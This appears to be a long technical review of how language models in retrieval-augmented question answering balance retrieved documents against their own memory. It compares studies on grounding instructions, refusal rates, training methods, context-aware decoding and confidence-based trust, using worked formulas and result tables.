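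Pandey's figures probably exaggerate the problem. The scoring required an exact match, so a right answer in different words counted as wrong. Accepting different wording would raise the 7B model's success rate on new questions with perfect retrieval from 14.6% to about 21%. The models were also compressed, and other small models, including the 8B models in RAGStress and Magic Mushroom, have used good passages far better. The result is a good reason to test a particular small model, but it doesn't show that small models in general cannot benefit.

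More passages do not always help either. In older tests, *RAGGED* (Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) found that Claude Haiku and several Llama models fell below their closed-book scores as passages were added, even when one of the passages contained the answer. GPT-3.5 improved, then levelled off. Most of the newer models in Cao and colleagues' study improved with more passages.

Cao and colleagues also tried a prompt that reduces reliance on the passages. The model first answers from memory, then sees that answer with the passages and answers again. This consistently raised robustness, but it could lower the best accuracy a model reached with retrieval. Seeing its first answer seems to make the model more likely to keep it, whether it is right or wrong, as the formula would predict for a lower g. Asking the model to select the relevant passages before answering did not improve robustness,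 perhaps because the unhelpful passages that a real search returns look too much like helpful ones.

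## Does looser grounding reduce hallucination without improving accuracy?

When Zhou and colleagues let commercial models disagree with the documents they were given, the models adopted the planted false answer on TriviaQA less than half as often as they did under the strict instruction. Their accuracy on the unedited documents hardly changed. These results could mean that looser grounding reduces hallucination without improving accuracy, but that depends on what the models did instead of giving the false answers.

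### Correct, wrong and declined answers

A response to a question with a known answer is correct, wrong or a refusal. As the scoring in *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) makes explicit, the three add up to the total:

correct + wrong + declined = 100%.

If the share of correct answers stays the same, the share of wrong answers can fall only if the share of refusals rises by the same amount. In a test that requires an answer to every question, fewer wrong answers always means higher accuracy.

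The quantities in the break-even formula show when looser grounding could have the supposed effect. Consider a model that always follows its evidence and declines when the evidence contains no answer. It answers a share q of the questions correctly and a share w wrongly, and declines a share u. If the same model relied on memory, it would answer a share m correctly and decline some share a, which leaves 1 − m − a wrong. Looser grounding moves the model from the first behaviour towards the second. Accuracy stays level if q = m, and wrong answers then become rarer only if

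a > u.

In words, the model must decline more often when it relies on memory than when it follows its documents. Here is an example with 100 questions:

| How the model answers | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its documents | 60 | 25 | 15 | 71% |
| Uses memory and often declines | 60 | 15 | 25 | 80% |
| Uses memory and rarely declines | 60 | 35 | 5 | 63% |

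The second row has ten fewer wrong answers than the first, but no more correct ones. The third row has ten more wrong answers than the first. The last column shows that the definition of accuracy also matters, because some studies measure it only over the questions a model answered. By that measure, the second row is more accurate than the first.

A model that is allowed to use its memory can still write an answer when its documents don't contain one, so we would usually expect fewer refusals, as in the third row. Fasolino's model, for example, declined every question when it had off-topic passages and a strict instruction. But Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that some models decline more often without documents. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of the questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% without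 documents and 19% with them.

These models meet the condition on refusals, but not the one on accuracy. Gemini declined every question when it had to answer from memory, so it got none right. On Musique, a set of questions that combine several facts, the small model Mistral 7B answered 7% correctly and 64% wrongly without documents, and declined 30%. With documents, it answered 29% correctly and 59% wrongly, and declined 12%. Taking the documents away would therefore have produced many more refusals, far fewer correct answers and slightly more wrong ones.

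### Unsupported claims and false ones

The claim also depends on what "hallucination" means. When groundedness falls, unsupported claims become more common by definition, so looser grounding can reduce only factual hallucination. It has the best chance of doing so when the documents are bad. If a model reads the guidebook's "1913" and still writes "1931" from memory, it avoids a false answer by giving an unsupported one, and it also becomes more accurate. Accuracy would stay the same only if the model gave no date.

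In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) gave models 50 facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". Canedo kept the facts needed to answer each question and replaced a growing share of the others with unrelated facts. As that share grew, faithfulness, the share of a model's cited facts that matched the supplied ones, fell from 0.914 to 0.888. Accuracy, measured as an F1 score, went from 0.579 to 0.583.

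Unsupported citations rose from 8.6% to 11.2% while accuracy stayed level, so the two measures can move separately. But the experiment does not test looser grounding, because Canedo changed the facts and kept the models and their instruction the same. The reason for the rise is also unclear. Canedo attributes it to models citing irrelevant facts more often, but under the study's definition, citing an irrelevant fact should count as faithful if the fact was in the prompt.

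Canedo also tried to change how the models used the facts by asking them to list their evidence before answering. This raised faithfulness by 0.028 and lowered F1 by 0.021. Both changes are small, but they again show that answers can become more faithful without becoming more accurate.

Some faithfulness scores don't fall when a system has no retrieved text. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a system scored about 0.90 with retrieved passages and 0.978 without them. The scoring tool checked for claims that contradicted the supplied text, and without any text there was nothing to contradict. The researchers recognised this as an artefact, but a reader who took the scores literally would conclude that removing the documents cut hallucination from about 10% to 2%.

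### Changing the instruction

*MisleadQA* (2026) comes closest to testing this directly. It compared two instructions and recorded correct answers, refusals and "lures", the wrong answers that the misleading texts suggest. The stricter instruction told models to answer only from text that applied to the question, not to correct that text from outside knowledge, and to decline if such text was missing or contradictory.

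| Text supplied | Outcome | Original instruction | Stricter instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading text that did not apply to the question | Correct | 56.8% | 7.0% |
| | Lure | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| | Declined | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| Text supporting the right answer | Correct | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Both texts | Correct | 98.8% | 93.8% |

Comparing the last two columns shows the effect of loosening the instruction. When the models had only the misleading text, the looser instruction raised correct answers by 50 percentage points and lures by 14, because the models answered many questions they would otherwise have declined. Factual errors and accuracy both increased, which contradicts both parts of the claim. The looser instruction would be the better choice unless a wrong answer did more than about 3.5 times as much harm as a right answer did good.

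Loosening the instruction also raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points when the models had a text that supported the right answer. The researchers warn that their stricter instruction changes several requirements at once, so these differences cannot be attributed to any one of them.

The stricter instruction required a model to give a false answer, rather than refuse, when a false text applied to the question and nothing contradicted it. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes Setiawan's related finding that telling small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. Looser grounding could help most when evidence is misleading, because a model that relies on its memory may avoid the error.

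Zhou and colleagues tested this situation, but the two results that seem to support the claim came from different documents. They measured the misleading rate on edited documents, using only questions whose answers the model already knew, and measured accuracy, which stayed flat, on unedited documents using all the questions. Unedited documents contain no planted errors, so there was little reason to expect the soft instruction to improve accuracy there.

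Any improvement in accuracy would appear on the edited documents. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a model had correctly answered "Tomb Raider" from memory. After reading the edited document, it switched to "Uncharted" under the strict instruction but kept "Tomb Raider" under the soft one. The soft instruction therefore prevented a hallucination and preserved a correct answer. The main results do not separate the other responses into correct answers, different errors and refusals, so it is unclear how typical this example is.

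Canedo also compared a strict prompt with a permissive one that invited models to use their own knowledge. When the supplied facts belonged to a different question, F1 was 0.005 under the strict prompt and 0.231 under the permissive one. Looser grounding seems to have greatly improved accuracy here, although the two prompts also produced answers in different formats.

With the correct facts, the difference in format was enough to reverse the result. The scoring program looked for a line beginning with "Answer:", which only the strict prompt required. If it found none, a backup rule tried to extract an answer from the free text. The permissive prompt scored 0.045 higher with the backup rule, and the strict prompt scored 0.039 higher without it. Both differences were statistically significant. Canedo therefore gives no estimate of how much the strict prompt lowers accuracy when the facts are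 correct. A better scoring program would still not settle the question about hallucination, because F1 gives zero to both refusals and completely wrong answers.

### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Some models give fewer wrong answers than others that are equally accurate. Joren and colleagues call a text sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. People labelled the texts for 115 difficult questions and found 63 sufficient and 52 insufficient. The table shows how many of these questions each model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined.

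| Model | Sufficient text: correct / wrong / declined | Insufficient text: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54 / 2 / 7 | 5 / 19 / 28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53 / 9 / 1 | 5 / 21 / 26 |
| GPT-4o | 52 / 8 / 3 | 12 / 8 / 32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49 / 11 / 3 | 4 / 10 / 38 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 45 / 16 / 2 | 5 / 18 / 29 |

With sufficient text, Claude gave one more correct answer than Gemini 1.5 Pro and seven fewer wrong ones. With insufficient text, four of the models answered four or five questions correctly, but their wrong answers ranged from 10 to 21. Refusals account for the difference in each case. The numbers are small and the models are from 2024, but the results illustrate how a model can give fewer wrong answers by refusing more often, with little change in the number of correct ones.

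Strict grounding requires a model to decline when the text is insufficient, so Gemini 1.5 Flash, which declined most often, came closest to what a strict developer would want. The models with fewer errors were therefore not necessarily more loosely grounded.

Training can also shift one model's responses between refusals and errors. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on questions and documents from Musique, always with the reference answer as the target. Refusals fell from 11.8% to zero, while correct answers rose from 28.8% to 31.4% and wrong answers from 59.4% to 68.6%.

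The reverse of this change would look much like the claim, with far fewer errors and little loss of accuracy. But the training changed how willing the model was to answer, and the results do not show whether it relied on the documents more or less. Training a model in the other direction is also hard. When Joren and colleagues replaced a fifth of the training answers with "I don't know", the model declined at most 2.2% of the questions, fewer than before any training. They note that training was unstable and that different checkpoints gave very different results.

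Refusing to answer can also reduce accuracy. On Musique, an automated check found the text insufficient for 55% of the questions, but GPT-4o still answered 61% of those correctly. Some of these answers came from memory, and others from partial clues or lucky guesses. If the model had declined all the questions with insufficient text, it would have lost about 34 points of accuracy and avoided at most 21 points of wrong answers.

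Joren and colleagues therefore built a filter that uses both the sufficiency of the text and the model's confidence. It raised the proportion of given answers that were correct by up to 2–10%, depending on the model and the share of questions answered. Because such a filter can only withhold answers, it can reduce hallucination without loosening the model's grounding, but it cannot increase the number of correct answers.

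### Finding facts and inventing them

Comparisons across more models show a similar separation. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open models on documents generated from a database of made-up facts, so that a program could check the answers. Some questions asked for facts in a single document, and others asked about people, things or details the documents did not mention. The table compares four models with prompts of about 32,000 tokens (word pieces).

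| Model | Found a fact that was present | Invented an answer that was absent |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 98.2% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% |

GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B found facts almost equally well, but Llama invented answers nearly fifteen times as often. Roig concludes that finding facts and resisting invention are separate abilities, and that the second depends more on a model's family than on its size. The GLM and MiniMax models generally invented few answers, while the Llama models invented many at every size.

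Both conclusions have limits. Roig describes the two abilities as weakly correlated, but the published scores for all 35 models give a correlation of about −0.7, so models that find facts well tend to invent less. The two abilities diverge mainly among models that are already good at finding facts. Model family also doesn't reliably predict how often a model invents answers. GLM 4.7 invented answers to 16% of the questions about absent facts, while GLM 4.6 went from 7% to 70% as the prompt grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens.

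These results show that two models can have equal accuracy on answerable questions and very different hallucination rates on unanswerable ones. They do not support looser grounding, because every invented answer was both false and unsupported. The facts were fictional, so a model could not have added anything correct from memory.

*GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models decline to answer questions when given real search results. Professional annotators checked about 35,000 passages for 2,366 questions and found too little evidence to answer 427 of them. GPT-4o declined 31% of those, more than any of the other ten models, and Mistral declined only 5%. When the evidence was sufficient, the models declined less than 3.5% of questions.

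In GaRAGe, models with better-supported answers also tended to decline more often when evidence was insufficient, with a rank correlation of about 0.75 across the 11 models. Amazon's Nova Lite was one clear exception. The passages fully supported 61% of its answers, close to GPT-4o's 63%, but it declined only 7.5% of the questions with insufficient evidence. A comparison of different models cannot show that tighter grounding causes refusals, but this one gives no sign that looser grounding does. Sorodoc and colleagues did not report how many of the answers that should have been refusals were false, so their figures concern unsupported claims more than factual errors.

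### When accuracy gives credit for memory

Accuracy alone does not show whether a correct answer came from the documents or from memory, so Do Rosario and colleagues looked separately at the 18 questions whose answers were missing from the collection. Here is how the three commercial systems did on all 1,000 questions, with a model that had no documents for comparison:

| System | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Answered when the collection lacked the answer |
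|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 98.1% |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 22.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 2.3% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| No documents | 28.6% | 55.4% | 16.0% | n/a |

Judged by the last column, Gemini was the most loosely grounded of the three systems. It gave the most correct answers and also the most wrong ones, though only by about one percentage point. Its accuracy figure includes 33 correct answers, across three runs, to questions that its documents could not answer, and does not distinguish them from the rest.

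To give credit for refusals, Do Rosario and colleagues awarded one point for a correct answer, zero for a refusal and −k for a wrong answer. A system that is right with probability p then gains by answering only if

p − k(1 − p) > 0, which means p > k/(k + 1).

With k = 4, for example, it should answer only if it is more than 80% confident. The researchers also counted every answer to the 18 missing-answer questions as wrong, even true ones.

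This last rule changes the ranking. With k = 9, CustomGPT.ai led Gemini by 0.645 to 0.588, but Gemini would lead by 0.698 to 0.665 if the true answers to the 18 questions counted as correct. With k = 1, OpenAI led Gemini by 0.925 to 0.916, but the same change would put Gemini ahead by 0.938 to 0.929. The systems' answers are the same either way, and the ranking changes only because fewer than 2% of the questions are scored under a different meaning of hallucination.

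The comparison does not isolate grounding, because the systems use different models, search methods and instructions. The researchers told the OpenAI and Gemini systems to decline when the collection had no answer. They could not give CustomGPT.ai this instruction, but it still declined most often. Outside the 18 questions, 89% of its refusals came when its search returned no sources, even though the collection contained the answers. Much of the gap in accuracy may therefore reflect the search and how the system responded when the search failed.

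### How far the claim holds

None of these studies varies groundedness alone and reports how often the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer. *MisleadQA* reports all three outcomes for one kind of text but combines several instructions. Zhou and colleagues changed only the instruction about which source to trust, but their main results don't separate correct answers from refusals. Zhang and colleagues asked each question with and without the key fact in the text and reported all three outcomes, but they changed the text rather than how closely the model followed it.

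The available evidence is still enough to reject the claim as a general law, since loosening the instruction in MisleadQA increased both correct answers and lures. Some models are equally accurate but have different error rates because they decline to answer at different rates, and nothing shows that the models with fewer errors were less grounded. The apparent support from Zhou and colleagues is mainly an effect of scoring that combines an error rate from one set of documents with accuracy from another.

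The claim could still be true of a model that declines to answer when its documents seem doubtful. Such a model might read "1913" in the guidebook, recall "1931", and decline to choose. Models do not seem to do this often without a strict instruction. In the MisleadQA experiments, models given contradictory texts, one true and one false, declined to answer 1.7% of the time under the original instruction and 44.5% under the stricter one.

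## Why do some models follow their evidence more closely than others?

The break-even formula treated g, the probability that a model adopts the answer its evidence supports, as given. But g depends on how strongly the model has memorized a different answer, how developers trained it, and how it selects each word of its response. Most ways of changing g affect how the model responds to both correct and incorrect documents, so making it less likely to ignore good evidence usually also makes it easier to mislead.

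### Firm and weak memories

Wu and colleagues found that models follow a document less often when they are more confident in their own answer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, measured something similar without looking at a model's probabilities. They asked each question in seven different wordings, without documents, and grouped the answers that agreed. The strength of the memory is then

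S = Σ (nᵢ/7) · log(nᵢ/7),

where nᵢ is the number of answers in group i. If all seven answers agree, S is 0, the highest possible score. If a model dates the Tarnhollow Bridge to 1931 four times, 1928 twice and 1913 once, S is about −0.96, and seven different answers would give −1.95. Li and colleagues called a memory strong if it scored at least −0.25. With seven wordings, this requires all the answers to agree, because even six out of seven gives −0.41. The score measures consistency, not truth, so a model that always answers "1928" also gets 0.

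The researchers then showed six models, now old, a short statement that contradicted each model's usual answer. Each model could choose its own answer, the statement's answer or "uncertain". All six kept their own answer more often when their memory was stronger. GPT-4 kept its own answer for 50% of the questions from Natural Questions but only 13% of those from PopQA, whose subjects are more obscure.

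This resistance helps only when the memory is right and up to date.

### Repeating a claim

Li and colleagues also varied how they presented the evidence. The table shows how often three of the models kept their own answer on Natural Questions.

| Evidence | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One statement | 50% | 19% | 26% |
| The same statement three times | 17% | 22% | 12% |
| The statement and two paraphrases | 11% | 10% | 9% |
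| Three sentences with supporting details | 40% | 13% | 12% |

(The last row uses slightly fewer questions, but the models' results with one statement were similar on that smaller set.)

The paraphrases influenced GPT-4's answers far more than extra details did, even though the paraphrases added no new information. Claude 3.5 rarely kept its own answer, but its rate of "uncertain" answers fell from 42% after one statement to 7% after a statement with two paraphrases.

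*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) compared the effect of repetition with that of evidence from different sources. Its dataset, GroupQA, contains 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and about 15,000 web paragraphs that support one side or the other. For 200 of the questions, Naphade gave four models up to ten paragraphs that opposed their initial answer, either taken from different pages or paraphrased from a single paragraph. The paraphrases changed 70% to 76% of the answers, depending on the model, and the paragraphs from different pages changed 63% to 68%.

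Naphade concludes that models mistake repetition for agreement among sources. That may be right, but the comparison has two weaknesses. GroupQA averages fewer than five paragraphs per side of a question, so the models may have received more paraphrases than different paragraphs. Three-quarters of the paragraphs also received automated labels of weak evidence, so some of the different paragraphs may have added little. With only one or two paragraphs, Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer more often when the paragraphs came from different pages.

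Still, both studies suggest that a claim can become more influential without any additional evidence for it. This could happen by accident when a search returns five rewrites of one press release, or someone could publish the rewrites deliberately. Naphade recommends removing near-duplicates and retrieving documents from the opposing side. When the prompt already contained one paragraph for each side, the models changed their answers less often and repetition had less influence.

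### Instruction tuning

Training also affects how much a model uses its documents. In the experiments by Yeh and Li, base models given a random document often answered from memory, while instruction-tuned models usually declined. An earlier study, *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024), found a similar contrast and tested which kind of model was better for RAG, using four pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The prompt was to extract the answer from the documents, or to write NO-RES if it was missing.

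The base models usually scored higher than their tuned versions. With five retrieved documents from TriviaQA, for example, Llama 2 7B answered 61% of the questions correctly and its tuned version answered 46%. The tuned version scored only 18% when it was prompted in the chat format used in its training.

Part of the base models' advantage came from not following the instruction to answer NO-RES when the documents lacked the answer. In those cases, base Llama 2 seldom wrote NO-RES and often gave the right answer from memory. The tuned version followed the instruction more often, though still only 30% of the time when it had one document. The instruction does not explain the whole gap, because the base models remained ahead after Cuconasu and colleagues removed it. But the tuned models' scores may understate how well they used the documents, because they tended to write long responses and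 the test cut responses off after a fixed number of tokens.

Models with similar accuracy can also differ widely in groundedness. Lee, Joo and colleagues (2023), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?*, scored 25 models on whether their responses included all the necessary facts from the documents and nothing from elsewhere. The base and tuned versions of Llama 2 13B gave the right answer about equally often, 82% and 85% of the time. But the base version scored only 26 out of 100 for grounding, compared with 56 for the tuned version, because it wrote long responses that mixed in material from memory.

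Instruction tuning also had a drawback. When Lee and colleagues added related documents that the question did not require, grounding scores fell further for the tuned models than for the base models. They suspect that tuning teaches a model to treat everything in its prompt as relevant.

### Making memory more accurate

Some methods for reducing factual hallucination help a model express facts it learned in training, but this can make the model less likely to use new information. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, tested several methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. Two of them, DoLa and ICD, adjust the probabilities of words as the model writes, and two others, ITI and TruthX, edit its internal activations.

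To measure how much a model relies on its context, the researchers put altered facts in the prompt, such as German being the official language of the United States, and asked questions that required reasoning from those facts. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B-Chat.

| Method | Accuracy on TruthfulQA, without documents | Answers that followed the altered facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 68.5% |
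| DoLa | 32.9% | 52.3% |
| ICD | 46.3% | 50.1% |
| ITI | 37.0% | 51.9% |
| TruthX | 54.2% | 26.7% |

TruthX gave the largest gain in accuracy and the largest loss of context reliance. But DoLa and ITI also reduced context reliance by more than 16 points without raising this measure of accuracy, so the loss is not simply the price of better answers. (DoLa did improve another TruthfulQA score.)

Some of the drop may reflect general damage to the models, since Bi and colleagues also counted responses in the wrong format as failures. They found more direct evidence of a shift towards memory in the models' word probabilities, where all the methods made words from the altered facts less likely and words from the remembered facts more likely.

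### Training a model to prefer the text

Several of the same researchers have also trained models in the opposite direction. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Each question came with a passage containing false facts. The preferred response followed the passage, and the rejected one gave the true answer.

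On the simplest questions in the test, the share of answers that followed the false passage rose from 24% to 74% for Qwen2-7B and from 62% to 92% for Llama 2 7B. Training on the preferred responses alone raised Qwen2-7B's share by less than one percentage point, so the contrast between preferred and rejected responses seems to have been essential.

Bi and colleagues cite the small change in the models' TruthfulQA scores as evidence that the training did no harm. TruthfulQA supplies no documents, so the scores show only that the models kept their knowledge, not whether they would still use it when a document was wrong. The training specifically rewarded them for setting that knowledge aside, so we would expect a model trained this way to replace more right answers with wrong ones if its search returned false documents. The researchers acknowledge that they have not extensively tested the method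 in ordinary RAG.

This training resembles a stronger version of the strict instruction in RAG-Stress. Like that instruction, it is riskier for a system that searches the web than for one whose answers are judged against the supplied text.

### Better answers, weaker use of evidence

Training can also reduce context reliance unintentionally, as on-policy distillation did with the small Qwen model in the study by Xu and colleagues. As this model, the student, wrote its own answers, a larger teacher model calculated its own probabilities for each possible next word, and training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

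The researchers also tried two simpler kinds of training and their own method, which uses pairs of documents. The edited papers in the table are those with the key fact changed.

| Training | Correct on original papers | Correct on edited papers | Kept the original answer after the edit | Declined when the evidence was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 22.0% |
| On correct answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 19.2% |
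| On the teacher's written reasoning | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 16.0% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 14.4% |
| On-policy distillation with paired documents | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% | 19.1% |

In the first four rows, each improvement on the original papers came with a decline on every other measure. The fourth column counts only questions that the model answered correctly from the original paper, so training changes which questions are counted. But the increase remains if we count all questions. The model gave the right answer and kept it after the edit on about 10% of questions before training and 19% after standard distillation.

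The effect of distillation seems to depend on the student's existing memory. Xu and colleagues divided the questions into four groups by how strongly the student preferred the original answer before distillation, without seeing the paper. Distillation increased the rate of keeping that answer by about 5 percentage points in the group with the weakest preference and 20 points in the group with the strongest. This fits the idea that training partly reinforced answers the student already favoured, although the researchers do not claim to have identified the internal mechanism.

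A model can become more accurate without relying less on the evidence. When Xu and colleagues told the teacher which passage determined the answer, the student scored 60.6% on the original papers and 52.6% on the edited ones, and it kept the original answer only 14.8% of the time. But this method requires someone to mark the decisive passage for every training question.

Their paired method instead gives the student each question with two documents that support different answers. It adds a penalty unless each document's answer scores higher than the other answer by a set margin:

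score(answer A | document A) − score(answer B | document A) ≥ m,

and the same with A and B exchanged. A model that gives the same answer regardless of the document cannot satisfy both conditions. The method kept 85% of distillation's gain on the original papers and recovered 66% of the loss on the edited ones.

Like Context-DPO, this teaches the model that the supplied document is always right. Xu and colleagues warn that following an edited document should not always count as a sign of trustworthiness, because evidence can be false.

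### An adjustable setting

Developers can also change context reliance without any training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, give the example of a model that reads that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answers that it has won twice. Their method, context-aware decoding, scores each possible next word y with and without the document, then combines the two scores:

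new score(y) = (1 + α) · s(y | question, document) − α · s(y | question).

Here s is the model's raw score for a word, which the model normally converts directly into a probability. When α is 0, the model writes as usual. A higher α gives more weight to words that the document made more likely.

Suppose there are only two possible answers about the Tarnhollow Bridge, "1931" and "1913", and treat each as a single word. The model wrongly remembers 1913 and gives 1931 a probability of only 10%. The county history raises this to 40%, which is not enough to change the answer. The odds of 1931 are therefore 1/9 without the document and 2/3 with it. For two answers, the formula gives

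new odds = (odds with the document)^(1 + α) / (odds without it)^α.

With α = 1, the new odds are (2/3)² ÷ (1/9) = 4, so the probability of the right answer rises to 80%.

Now suppose the model correctly remembers 1931, and the misprinted guidebook raises the probability of "1913" from 10% to 40%. Without the adjustment, the model would still answer "1931". With α = 1, the adjustment raises the probability of the wrong answer to 80%. The formula uses only the change in the model's scores, so it cannot distinguish a correction from a misprint. With α = 0.5, the retrieved answer would have a probability of 62% in both cases.

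The adjustment can even make a model reject an answer that the document supports. If a model gives "1931" a probability of 99% from memory and 90% after reading the county history, α = 1 gives adjusted odds of 9² ÷ 99 ≈ 0.82. The probability of "1931" falls to 45% because the formula amplifies the small drop from 99% to 90%. A document that does not change the scores has no effect, whatever the value of α.

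Shi and colleagues tested the method with α = 1 on Natural Questions, using both the true documents and copies with a false answer inserted.

| Model | Gave the right answer from the true document | Gave the false answer from the altered document |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 23.8% → 34.0% | 9.6% → 37.7% |
| GPT-Neo-20B | 22.8% → 32.1% | 16.1% → 36.8% |
| OPT-13B | 29.2% → 32.2% | 18.8% → 36.9% |
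| FLAN-T5-11B | 85.5% → 82.5% | 73.0% → 77.1% |

The study counts the increases in both columns as successes, but those in the second column are bad for a reader who wants the truth. For the first three models, the method raised the use of false answers by two to six times as many points as it raised right answers. Not every new false answer replaced a right one, since these models may often have been wrong anyway. FLAN-T5-11B, which already used its documents well, became less accurate with true documents and easier to mislead with false ones.

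The method suits summarization better, because a correct summary has to match the document. With α = 0.5, it raised LLaMA-30B's factual consistency score on one set of news articles from 77 to 88.

### Does size predict reliance?

Larger models memorize more facts, so we might expect them to follow documents less, and some results support this. When Shi and colleagues tested OPT models with altered documents, the larger ones gained more from context-aware decoding, which suggests that they had been relying more on memory. Bi and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B followed false passages 62% of the time, Llama 2 13B 55% and GPT-4o 12%.

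The figure for GPT-4o depends heavily on the test. In ClashEval, it followed wrong documents instead of its own correct answers 61% of the time. Bi and colleagues chose especially popular subjects, on which a model's memory is likely to be strong. They also did not count a response as faithful if it mentioned the original answer, so a model that reported the passage's claim and then corrected it would have scored zero.

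Naphade measured how far documents moved the probability of a "yes" answer in ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The fitted curve was

shift = 0.180 · x^(−0.097),

where x is the number of parameters in billions. This gives a shift of 0.18 for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 0.12 for one with 70 billion, so a seventyfold increase in size reduced the shift by only a third. The curve explained less than half of the variation among the models, and the test used just 100 questions.

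Naphade also reports that an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was about ten times as responsive as Llama-3.1-70B, but this comparison is probably misleading. The responsiveness figures nearly match the changes in each model's average probability of "yes", in which shifts towards "yes" and "no" cancel out. The documents changed 17% of the DeepSeek model's answers and 12% of Llama's, a much smaller difference.

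Other results do not follow the pattern. In Li and colleagues' study, Llama 2 70B kept its own answer on Natural Questions 3% of the time, compared with 7% for Llama 2 7B. Llama 3.2 3B, which was the smallest model and had the weakest memory, kept its answer 26% of the time. Claude 3.5 had a strong memory but seldom kept its own answer, because it often chose "uncertain" instead.

Lee and colleagues measured groundedness rather than context reliance, but they also found that training mattered more than size. The tuned Llama 2 models scored 52 with 7 billion parameters, 56 with 13 billion and 57 with 70 billion, a range of 5 points, while the base and tuned versions of the 13-billion-parameter model differed by 30 points. Size therefore seems to be a weak guide to how closely a model follows its documents, and developers who switch models would need to measure this again.

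## Can a model learn to follow good evidence and set aside bad?

Context-aware decoding with a fixed setting strengthens the influence of every document, both the accurate county history and the misprinted guidebook. Ideally, a model would follow the county history and set aside the guidebook. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, call this ability situated faithfulness. A model with this ability weighs its confidence in its memory against its confidence in the document, and answers correctly whether the document is right or wrong.

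### What varying trust could gain

The quantities in the break-even formula show the possible gain. As before, q, w and u are the shares of questions with good, misleading and irrelevant evidence, and m is closed-book accuracy. Assume that the model uses its memory whenever the evidence contains no answer. Its accuracy is then

- m if it never follows the evidence,
- q + um if it always does,
- q + (1 − q)m if it follows only the good evidence.

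With m = 60%, q = 70%, w = 20% and u = 10%, these scores are 60%, 76% and 88%. A model that follows evidence at a fixed rate, regardless of its quality, scores between 60% and 76%, so only a model that distinguishes good evidence from bad can do better.

To distinguish them, the model needs two estimates. Suppose its own answer is right with probability c, a document's answer is right with probability d, and the two are independent. If the answers differ, at most one is right. The document is the better choice when

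d(1 − c) > c(1 − d), which simplifies to d > c.

If guidebooks are right 80% of the time and one contradicts a model's answer of "1931", the model should keep its answer if it is 90% sure, but follow the guidebook if it is only 30% sure. Both the model's confidence and the guidebook's reliability are hard to estimate, however.

### Methods that shift trust in one direction

Many methods make a model rely more or less on its documents without estimating either probability well. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods on up to nine models. The methods included further training, better prompts, a pair of checking agents, two adjustments to word probabilities, and two ways of switching off attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between words.

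The models read relevant, conflicting and irrelevant texts from three datasets. On the two more realistic datasets, the average gain across the three kinds of text was close to zero. Switching off the attention heads associated with memory helped models follow conflicting texts but made irrelevant ones more distracting. ACD, a decoding method designed to resist irrelevant text, made irrelevant texts less distracting but made models worse at following conflicting ones. The checking agents helped with irrelevant texts but did little for relevant or conflicting ones.

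Three of the methods raised every model to a perfect score on the third dataset, CounterFact, whose texts are simple statements written to contradict what models know. The same methods brought no similar gains on the realistic datasets, so success on simple artificial conflicts is weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere.

CUB only partly tests situated faithfulness, because its main score, like FaithEval's, rewards a model for following a conflicting text even if the text is false. The score rewards a model for setting a text aside only when the text is irrelevant, and DRUID, one of the realistic datasets, contains only about 17 examples of irrelevant text.

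### Using the model's confidence

Huang and colleagues tested methods that try to estimate which source is right. They paired each question with one right document and one wrong one, so a model that can answer a share m of the questions from memory can score at most about (1 + m)/2. The table shows GPT-4o mini's scores averaged over six datasets. The model scored 59% from memory alone.

| Method | Accuracy with right documents | Accuracy with wrong documents | Share of wrong documents above which it beats the ordinary prompt |
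|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, which tells the model to use the document | 93% | 10% | |
| Follow the document if confident in the document's answer | 88% | 19% | 39% |
| Keep the closed-book answer if confident in it | 81% | 52% | 22% |
| Reason step by step about which source to trust | 87% | 52% | 13% |
| Warn that the document may be wrong | 92% | 46% | 4% |

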